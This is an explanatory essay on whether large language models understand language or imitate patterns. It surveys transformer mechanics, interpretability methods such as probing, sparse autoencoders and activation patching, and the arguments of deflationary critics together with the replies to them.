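# Understanding or pattern imitation: what the inner workings of language models show

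## The question, and how a language model works inside

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and an automatic procedure tunes the weights on a huge body of text until the predictions are good. Because engineers don't write the rules the model uses to reach its probabilities, people have to study the tuned network to find out what it computes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree on whether any of this computation counts as understanding.

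According to the deflationary view, language models perform well by imitating patterns in text, without understanding. The interpretive view holds that mechanisms found inside language models justify saying that the models understand, in some stated sense. Much of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers read and alter a trained network's internal states to try to work out which computations it performs.

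Any current language model will continue the unfinished sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" with "Francisco", and it could do so in at least two ways. It could have stored only which strings tend to follow which. That would be enough here, because "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" appear close together in an enormous number of documents. Or it could form an internal state that represents the bridge, the same state whether the bridge is named or described as the orange one across the strait, and derive the location from what it has linked to that state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the same bridge to explain what a concept inside a model might be.

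The word "Francisco" looks the same whichever way the model produced it. Asking more questions helps a little, because a crude string-matcher will soon fail if we describe the bridge without naming it or ask in Portuguese. But the training text is so large that hardly anyone can say which phrasings it lacks, and a big enough stock of shallow cues might cover the rephrasings too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the interpretability field, points out that results on a finite set of test questions do not establish the mechanism behind them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recalls a well-known example from image recognition, in which models correctly identified fish by using the fingers of the fishermen holding them as a cue.

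We can investigate empirically which computation produced "Francisco", but whether that kind of computation amounts to understanding also depends on what we mean by understanding. Even a full account of the mechanism would therefore leave room for disagreement.

### What the training task settles

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In training, the model receives a passage up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The procedure compares this output with the token that really came next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard measure of error, the cross-entropy loss:

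loss = − Σ log p(token k | all tokens before k)

The sum includes every position in the training text. If the model gives "Francisco" a probability of 0.9 after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", that position adds about 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms), compared with about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this over all the text.

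The loss at a position depends only on the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A store of strings and a representation of the bridge incur the same loss there if both assign 0.9 to "Francisco". One method may do better over the whole corpus, because it covers more sentences or takes up fewer weights, but the formula does not determine which. Beckmann and Queloz, who defend the interpretive view, therefore hold that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model fulfils it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) takes the same side, accepting that engineers build and train these models for next-token prediction and objecting only to the word "just".

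A next-token predictor can in principle express any distribution over texts, including the texts of a writer who understands the subject. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that this follows because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The same paper warns that the usual way of training can still fail to find a good predictor, even on a straightforward task. Models that do master a task may also do so in different ways. In the experiments of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models that learned to follow rearrangements of three items each settled on one of two mechanisms, and preliminary training could make either one more likely.

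### Predicting by counting

The simplest language models do nothing except count. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from the n − 1 words before it. For pairs of words (bigrams), the estimate is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times its first word occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work this out on 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. Part of their count table looks like this:

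| Word | Occurrences | then "want" | then "to" | then "eat" | then "Chinese" | then "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,533 | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| want | 927 | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| to | 2,417 | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 |
| eat | 746 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Chinese | 158 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

The probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. Multiplying five such fractions gives the probability that "I" continues as "want to eat Chinese food", which is 0.33 × 0.66 × 0.28 × 0.021 × 0.52, or about 0.0007. "To" never precedes "food" in these sentences, so the basic model gives "directions to food stalls" a probability of zero. To avoid this, practical systems shift a little probability to word pairs that are missing from the corpus.

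A bigram model predicts each word from only the word before it. It assigns the same probabilities after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" as after "The Alamo is in San", although the bridge is in San Francisco and the Alamo is in San Antonio. A 5-gram model does better because it uses the previous four words, which include "Bridge" or "Alamo". But longer sequences appear less often in text, so their probabilities are harder to estimate. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to give good estimates for whole sentences, since people constantly write new ones. Engineering has still made much longer n-grams usable. The infini-gram project, which they describe, looks up n-grams of any length in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

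An n-gram model only matches strings and has no representation of a bridge as distinct from the word "bridge". It is therefore the natural comparison for the deflationary view that a large language model does the same kind of thing, at much greater scale and with more flexibility.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a passage in parallel through a stack of blocks with the same structure. The stack usually has 12 to 96 blocks or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Most interpretability researchers describe the network in terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

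Each token begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token, together with information about its position. This list starts the token's residual stream, the running vector which every layer reads from and adds to. A block has two layers, attention and feed-forward, and updates the vector h of each token in two steps:

h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + feedforward(h′)

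A rescaling step before each layer keeps the numbers in a workable range. Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers added. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the result is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The current token's query encodes what to look for, an earlier token's key encodes what to match against that query, and its value holds the information to pass on. The head takes the dot product of the current query with each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each list. The softmax function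 turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the values in these proportions, and a last matrix converts the result into an addition to the current token's stream. At "San", for instance, a head could put most of its weight on "Bridge" and bring over information from the stream at "Bridge". Heads can use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer.

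The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list (2,048 numbers from 512 in the original design), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Researchers usually call the entries of the longer list neurons. Setting negatives to zero lets the layer respond to combinations of conditions that no linear operation could pick out.

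After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into the output distribution. The program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no blocks, just an embedding followed by an unembedding. No information can pass between tokens, so the model can at best approximate bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". With a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, the model becomes a bigram model plus what they call skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". One such rule, with "Bridge" as A and "San" as B, would be enough to finish the example sentence. A stack of dozens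 of blocks can also carry out far longer computations, in which one layer builds on the output of another. The architecture is therefore compatible with both views of what happens at "San".

### Activation space, features and circuits

An activation is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Similar inputs tend to produce points that are close together.

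A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one property or thing and that later computation uses. The dot product of the activation with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, since some concepts may not lie along a straight line. Single neurons would be easier to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This would work because few features are active at once, so the overlap causes little interference.

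Training a language model to predict the next token can also produce features that don't help predict that token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) distinguishes three ways a feature can arise. In direct learning, the feature improves the prediction at its own position. In precaching, attention can carry the feature to a later position, where it is useful. In circuit sharing, the feature is a by-product of weights that are useful elsewhere in the text.

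A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers draw it as a graph, with heads, feed-forward layers or features as nodes and arrows showing how information flows between them. For the bridge sentence, a candidate circuit might consist of an early layer that combines "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature, a head that carries the result to "San", and a later layer that raises the logit of "Francisco".

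### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text is about California. The simplest test is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property off the model's activations. The researcher collects activations x from labeled texts and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that the sign of w·x + b gives the label. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which is positive, so the probe labels the text "California". An activation of (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which is negative, so the probe labels the text "elsewhere". If the probe is also accurate on texts not used to fit it, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

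That is a correlation, and a probe alone cannot establish more. The language model's weights were fixed before the probe was trained, and the procedure does not check whether any later layer uses the direction w. A model's activations could clearly encode "California" without that information affecting its output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments on this point, including one that led researchers to conclude that probes do not always pick out features the model uses. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses.

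A probe also requires the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, often four to eight times as long, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, presses most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in the model's activation space. To find out what it responds to, people (or another language model) look at the texts that activate it most and propose a label. The label rests on correlation as well. A sparse autoencoder delivers candidates for features, and an intervention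 has to show that the model makes use of them.

An intervention changes an internal state to see how the output changes. In steering, the researcher picks a direction v and replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder, as when Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a Golden Gate Bridge feature, or from the weights of a probe. Another common method is to take the average activation over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. If the output shifts towards the property as α grows, the direction has a causal influence on the output. However, the influence may come through a side effect of adding the vector, and a large α can put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

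Ablation instead removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, or subtracts from h only the part along one direction. The researcher then measures how far performance falls. For the bridge sentence, a suitable measure is the logit of "Francisco" minus the logit of "Antonio". A sharp drop means that the component was necessary for this answer, at least in the network as it stood. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because a second component may supply the same information.

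Swapping, which the literature calls activation patching, replaces an activation with one from a different input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as three runs of the model, adapted here to the Golden Gate Bridge example. The first run processes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" and stores the activations. The second processes "The Alamo is in San", which the model should complete with "Antonio". The third repeats the Alamo prompt but inserts, at one layer and one token, the stored activation from the bridge run. If the answer changes to "Francisco", the inserted activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later layers used it.

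A single changed answer like this could still come from a narrow cue that only makes the word "Francisco" more likely. A stronger test makes the swap at the landmark's name and varies the question, asking which city the landmark is in, what colour it is, or what it spans. A cue for one word would change only the first answer, while a state that represents the bridge should change all three.

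## The deflationary view and its different versions

Language-processing researchers who responded to a 2022 survey split about evenly on whether some models trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cites the survey. It also quotes the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The linguist Emily Bender goes further. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared language models to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers, and said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this is wrong, since chatbots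 answer factual questions correctly far more often than a random device would. She presumably means that nothing in the system aims at truth, so the same process produces both true and false sentences.

People who hold the deflationary view often fail to distinguish four claims. The first is that models look up and recombine stored text. The second is that models generalise, but only through a large collection of shortcuts. The third is that text alone cannot teach meaning, however good the predictions get. The fourth is that a language model, like a library, is the wrong sort of thing to understand anything. An experiment that refutes one of these claims may have no bearing on another. For example, someone could accept that a model has learned a general procedure for addition and still deny that it knows what a number is.

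### Looking answers up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the words exchanged so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as an intelligent person's, but all the intelligence behind them would be the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces that behaviour. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, and Beckmann and Queloz use it to explain the deflationary view, which holds that a language model is a real and somewhat more flexible approximation of Blockhead.

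No network could store the whole lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even ten sensible choices at each step would give 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens. A defender of the lookup claim therefore has to say that models store some text and adapt it to new questions. Mitchell names Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, among those who attribute the success of language models to this "approximate retrieval".

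Models do memorise. Even Beckmann and Queloz accept evidence that models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word and that they learn n-gram statistics. Memorisation can also inflate test scores. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay of June 2026 in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The older problems, or very similar ones, were probably in the training data. The comparison doesn't show how the model solved any newer problems it got right.

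The retrieval claim depends heavily on the word "approximate". To retrieve a fact about the Golden Gate Bridge from a question in Portuguese about an orange bridge, a system has to match the question with text that shares hardly any words with it. Something in the system must detect what the two have in common, and this makes the retrieval claim start to resemble the interpretive view. The swapping test described earlier, with several questions about one landmark, would provide evidence against lookup if the questions' wordings did not appear in the training text.

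François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, has defended an intermediate position. He argues that models store program templates, which are reusable procedures with gaps for new inputs, and perform poorly when no stored template fits. This goes beyond lookup, because a template for long division would work on numbers that appear in no document. Whether newer models can assemble a procedure they have not stored is a separate experimental question.

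### Many shortcuts in place of one general method

A system can do well on examples it has never seen and still rely on something superficial. Mitchell gives three cases from before large language models. A network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant tended to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the malignant photographs of its training set. A language model that judged whether one sentence implied another relied on features such as how many words the two sentences shared. A program that had learned to play the video game Breakout did far worse after researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. These systems used heuristics, narrow shortcuts that give the right answer in some cases without following the general rule, rather than simply looking up stored answers.

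Mitchell contrasts heuristics with world models, which she describes as compressed models that capture causes and let a person simulate what would happen. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can help answer. A lookup table covers only a fixed set of questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show the relative positions of Mercury and Earth tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. In early 2025 Mitchell placed the best-supported findings about language models at the level of maps and orreries, and knew of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator.

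Researchers have also looked for heuristics inside networks. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, discusses a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Student researchers found that one of its neurons represented a very specific rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's. The students conjectured that the network works out the board by adding up many such rules, some of which contradict each other, and that the total is almost always right. Mitchell called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine concluded more broadly that generative AI systems appear to learn such bags of heuristics instead of world models. Much of the detailed evidence came from networks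 that play one game or do one kind of task, so it supports this broader conclusion only weakly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, makes a related complaint. In classical software, programmers write the world model explicitly. A video game, for instance, keeps a record of the map, the positions of the characters and what the player is carrying. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus argues that language models are built to work without such structures, and that this makes them prone to failure. He is right that engineers don't write a world model into a language model. But training could still produce something that does the same job, and the only way to find out is to examine the trained network.

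The claim that a network relies on heuristics comes in degrees. A large set of overlapping rules that gets the Othello board right almost every time carries information about the board, and the network uses it. A deflationist who accepts this grants that the network has an internal representation but denies that it is compact or general enough to count as understanding. Mitchell thinks that people use a mix of abstract models and heuristics. She suspects that limits on memory and processing speed force people to abstract, while a network with billions of weights has room for an enormous number of special rules. To test whether the Othello network has anything more abstract, she asks whether it could adapt to a 10×10 board. The corresponding evidence inside a network would be a single circuit that handles the full range of a task, including cases unlike the training examples, and whose removal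 impairs performance across that whole range.

### The octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers use it to convey. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes over that islander's side of the conversation.

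Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise that followed earlier inventions. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never been able to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, separate two conclusions in this argument. If grasping meaning is identifying the object or situation in the world that an expression refers to, then a system that has only text cannot do it, more or less by definition. Bender and Koller also conclude that such a system could not even emulate understanding, which is a prediction about behaviour. But current chatbots do give usable advice about bears and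 sticks. A defender can reply that these chatbots have read far more than two islanders' messages, including a great deal about bears, so the emergency isn't new to them as it was to the octopus. That reply is fair, but it also shows how much practical knowledge a system can pick up from text.

Bender supports the first conclusion with evidence about children, noting in her lecture slides that babies need interaction to learn a language and do not learn one merely from television or radio. This evidence is about human infants, and it leaves open whether another kind of learner, with vastly more text, could learn a language differently. Others reject the demand for grounding altogether. Borchmann (2025), for example, holds in *Language Models Model Language* that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words.

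### A theorem about learning from text

Merrill and colleagues formalized the prediction about emulation, starting from a counterargument that Bender and Koller had considered. Program code often contains checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", and programmers mostly write checks that pass. Code therefore provides some evidence of what its expressions mean, and ordinary sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" may do the same. Merrill and colleagues asked whether a perfect learner with unlimited data could recover the meanings from such evidence.

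In their model, each expression e has a value in each context κ, where the context is the text around it. The learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It uses the answers to turn every expression into a representation μ(e). A second program, δ, has no access to the oracle and must decide from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal there. The learner emulates the language if

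value(e, κ) = value(e′, κ) exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) is true

for all contexts and all expressions that are valid in them. A single pair of programs μ and δ has to achieve this for every language in the class under study.

This is possible for some languages. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner can then go through all possible strings in a fixed order and represent each expression by the position of the first string the oracle marks as equal to it. "2+6" and "8" get the same position, so δ only has to compare two numbers.

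The negative result concerns languages in which a name can have different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of such languages, whose small programs define a function, leq(), that returns whether a number n is less than M. The program text shows n but not the value of M. The languages differ only in this value, which can be any natural number or infinity.

Suppose M is infinite, so that leq() is always true. The learner queries the oracle on whether leq() equals True for various values of n, always gets a yes, and must eventually stop to produce its representations. Say the largest n it tried was 1,000. If M had been 1,001, every answer would have been the same, and so would the representations. Yet at n = 1,001 the function is true in the language with infinite M and false in the other. Since δ receives the same input in both cases, it must get one of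 them wrong. No finite number of queries avoids the problem, because some finite M always lies beyond the largest n tried.

The result is correct but depends on strong assumptions. There is no upper limit on n, and the definition of emulation allows no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Values in the model also depend only on the surrounding text, whereas in English "the dog" can refer to different dogs depending on the world outside the text. Merrill and colleagues expect this difference to make natural language harder to learn, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural language. A person who had seen only finitely many of these programs run would fail in the same way as the machine. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can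 learn from finitely many examples of this kind, and it distinguishes people from language models only if people have some other way to find out the hidden value.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrots", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, such as their environmental impact and the biases in their training data. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argued that the text it generates has no "communicative intent" behind it and rests on no model of the world or of the reader's thoughts, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

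The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through this passage line by line. He is sympathetic to it, and finds no intent to communicate in the model beyond that of the company that built it. He takes the denial of a world model to mean that the text reflects how people talk about the world, and that the model does not consult the world itself. He argues that giving a chatbot live data on train departures would make it more useful but wouldn't change this, because the data reaches the model as more text. He finds the denial of any model of the reader the hardest to accept, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers.

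These denials differ in how well experiments could test them. If researchers found an internal state that tracks where the characters in a story are, and altering it changed the system's answers, it would be hard to maintain that the system produces text without any model of the world. Someone could still object, as Salvaggio does, that the state derives only from language, and the experiment wouldn't answer that objection. It is also unclear what internal state would count as an intention to communicate, so anyone testing for one has to define it first.

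Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). (She is not Melanie Mitchell, who made the argument about heuristics.) She says the phrase names a faulty inference: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce it. She is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. But this doesn't show that the models lack understanding, and evidence from inside the models doesn't rely on their fluency.

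### The wrong kind of thing

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, a position Melanie Mitchell sets out in *Jagged Intelligence*. On this view, a language model belongs with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which give people access to what others have worked out and help them coordinate on a large scale. Asking whether a model understands would then make as little sense as asking whether a library understands its books. The comparison also matters for copyright. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted text by pointing out that people learn from textbooks too, and Mitchell observes that this defence would make no sense for a library.

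Farrell and his co-authors describe what the technology does in a society, and their description could be accurate whatever researchers find inside a model. But it doesn't by itself rule out understanding. A calculator is a technology, and it really does add. Concluding that a cultural technology has no understanding takes a further premise about what understanding requires. Mitchell's candidates include a body, curiosity, active involvement in the world, and concern about the consequences of one's actions. If understanding requires a body, no feature or circuit could give it to a text-only model.

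Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors argue that a chatbot is best described as playing a role. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot may not have picked one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot plays a character who has thought of an object, and several versions of that character remain possible until the reveal.

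Researchers could test part of this by checking whether one object can be identified from the model's activations before the reveal, and whether swapping its representation for another object's changes the later answers. An early commitment would count against Shanahan's description of that game, but it would not refute the role-play view as a whole, since an actor can also decide on something in advance. Role-play is also compatible with a good deal of knowledge. To play a doctor convincingly over a long consultation, a system needs to get the medicine right, no matter whose beliefs we think its words express.

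Several critics have recently turned to how people should talk about these systems and what to do about them. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing a computer system by what people build it or use it to do, and avoiding metaphors about cognition. In August, Bender (2026) announced a piece with Decca Muldowney on how to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and move towards firm resistance to AI. In November, Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introduced an interview with Gebru, Bender's 2021 co-author, about what language models are, the environmental harm from data centres, and whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme. Questions of resources and power do not depend on how a model represents concepts, so someone could accept every finding in interpretability research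 and still favour resistance, or deny that models understand and still welcome the technology.

### What findings inside a model could change

| Claim | Internal evidence against it | What such evidence would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup: models recombine memorised text | One state responds to the same thing under wordings absent from the training text, and swapping it changes several answers | How much of the model's other output comes from memory |
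| Shallow heuristics: models generalise through many shortcuts | One compact circuit handles the whole range of a task, including unfamiliar cases, and removing it damages them all | Whether the model handles other tasks in the same way |
| Form without meaning: text alone cannot teach meaning | A state tracks a described situation and controls the answers, which counts against the denial of any world model | Whether meaning requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate |
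| Wrong kind of thing: models are technologies or role-players | Early, stable commitments would weaken parts of the role-play view; nothing inside bears on the cultural-technology view | Whether a technology or a role-player can understand |

If a critic first claims that a model only does lookup, and then answers each new finding by saying that the model still has no contact with the world, the critic has switched to a different claim. The new claim may be right, but the findings have then refuted the first one.

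### Parsimony and "just" predicting the next token

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) analyses two general strategies for arguing that language models lack mental states. In the robustness strategy, deflationists argue that a model that really had an ability would not fail on easy variations of a task. In the etiological strategy, they argue that once we know how engineers trained a model, or how it computes its output, we have no reason to explain its behaviour in mental terms. The four authors, two of whom work at Google, conclude that neither strategy is decisive.

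"It's just predicting the next token" is an etiological argument, meaning that it appeals to how the model came about. Grzankowski and colleagues say it makes understanding superfluous only if the explanation in terms of prediction competes with the explanation in terms of understanding and is the better of the two. They doubt that the two compete. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by what the person believed about the weather or by what neurons did, and most people accept both explanations. Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of a logical argument. It could do so by reasoning or by recalling a famous example, and the training objective would be the same in both cases.

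*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* adds that a reductionist could equally say the model only multiplies numbers rather than predicting words. Anyone who finds that description too low-level to be useful has accepted that the most basic true description of a system need not be the best one. The phrase "next token predictor" also poorly describes how companies now use the models. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, a model that can call tools and receive the results works in a loop, where its predictions amount to choices of action.

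Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism", the habit of dismissing models as "just" something without saying which ability they lack. By the same reasoning, they write, humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction. The comparison illustrates that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, though they concede that it is imperfect, because our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a body of online text. They also note that companies train most current models further, using human feedback and rule-based rewards, so it is often false that a model has learned only to predict the next token.

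The other form of Justaism that Hussain and colleagues discuss is "it's just a machine". This argument is logically valid if cognition is human by definition, but they find that definition unproductive. Scientists once reserved the terms "emotion" and "self-awareness" for humans and later found it useful to extend them to other animals. Hussain and colleagues explicitly leave aside Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, as well as research on specific deficits, and they make no positive case that models have cognition. Their rebuttal therefore counters the slogan but does not weaken the more carefully stated versions of the deflationary view.

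Parsimony seems a better reason for deflation. Beckmann and Queloz call the absence of understanding the most parsimonious explanation of what language models do, though they go on to argue against it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. The explanation that a model was trained to predict the next token is compatible with any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. If a model correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, the hypothesis that it can represent other people's beliefs predicts that it will succeed on many related stories. The fact that it was trained on next-token prediction gives no reason to expect either success or failure.

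This reply answers the slogan but not the claim about shallow heuristics, which does make predictions. If the model relies on cues in the wording, it should fail when someone rewrites the story to remove them. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that the pattern-matching hypothesis makes this prediction. Parsimony does not clearly favor either heuristics or a general mechanism, because the result depends on what one counts. A bag of heuristics introduces no new kind of mental state, but it may need thousands of separate rules where a general procedure would need one circuit. Researchers can only find out which of the two a network contains by examining its inner workings.

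Critics can also use etiological arguments to rule out understanding altogether. Grzankowski and colleagues cite the stochastic parrots paper, which infers that models lack understanding because their training history involves no real communication. They reply that a model may well learn to represent people's mental states, especially when engineers train it against a reward model that estimates human preferences, and that nobody has established which kind of history understanding requires. The first reply establishes only that models could have such representations, and experiments on activations could help to decide whether they do. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that etiological arguments sometimes succeed. Training text is full of descriptions of pain and joy, which plausibly fully explains why a model can produce such descriptions.

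### Brittleness

Failures on easy questions are probably the most persuasive evidence for the deflationary view. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes tests by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. The models performed much worse on such problems than on the originals. A system that subtracts the five smaller kiwis has responded to the form of the sentence and missed that their size doesn't affect the total.

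Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would suspect cheating or memorised answers. But a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", and one explanation is that they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters, which would make the failure more like a problem of perception than of reasoning.

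People also make systematic mistakes on tasks they are generally able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died, or so that it stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly, but they do not claim that this proves models can reason.

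Tests of this sort have two further problems. A new question should not be a trivial variation on one in the training data, but researchers have no agreed measure of how different it has to be. They also have to decide which features of human performance are essential to an ability. For instance, people often feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and a strict theory might count that discomfort as part of having a belief. Under that theory, a model that lacked the discomfort would have no beliefs, however well it used the information.

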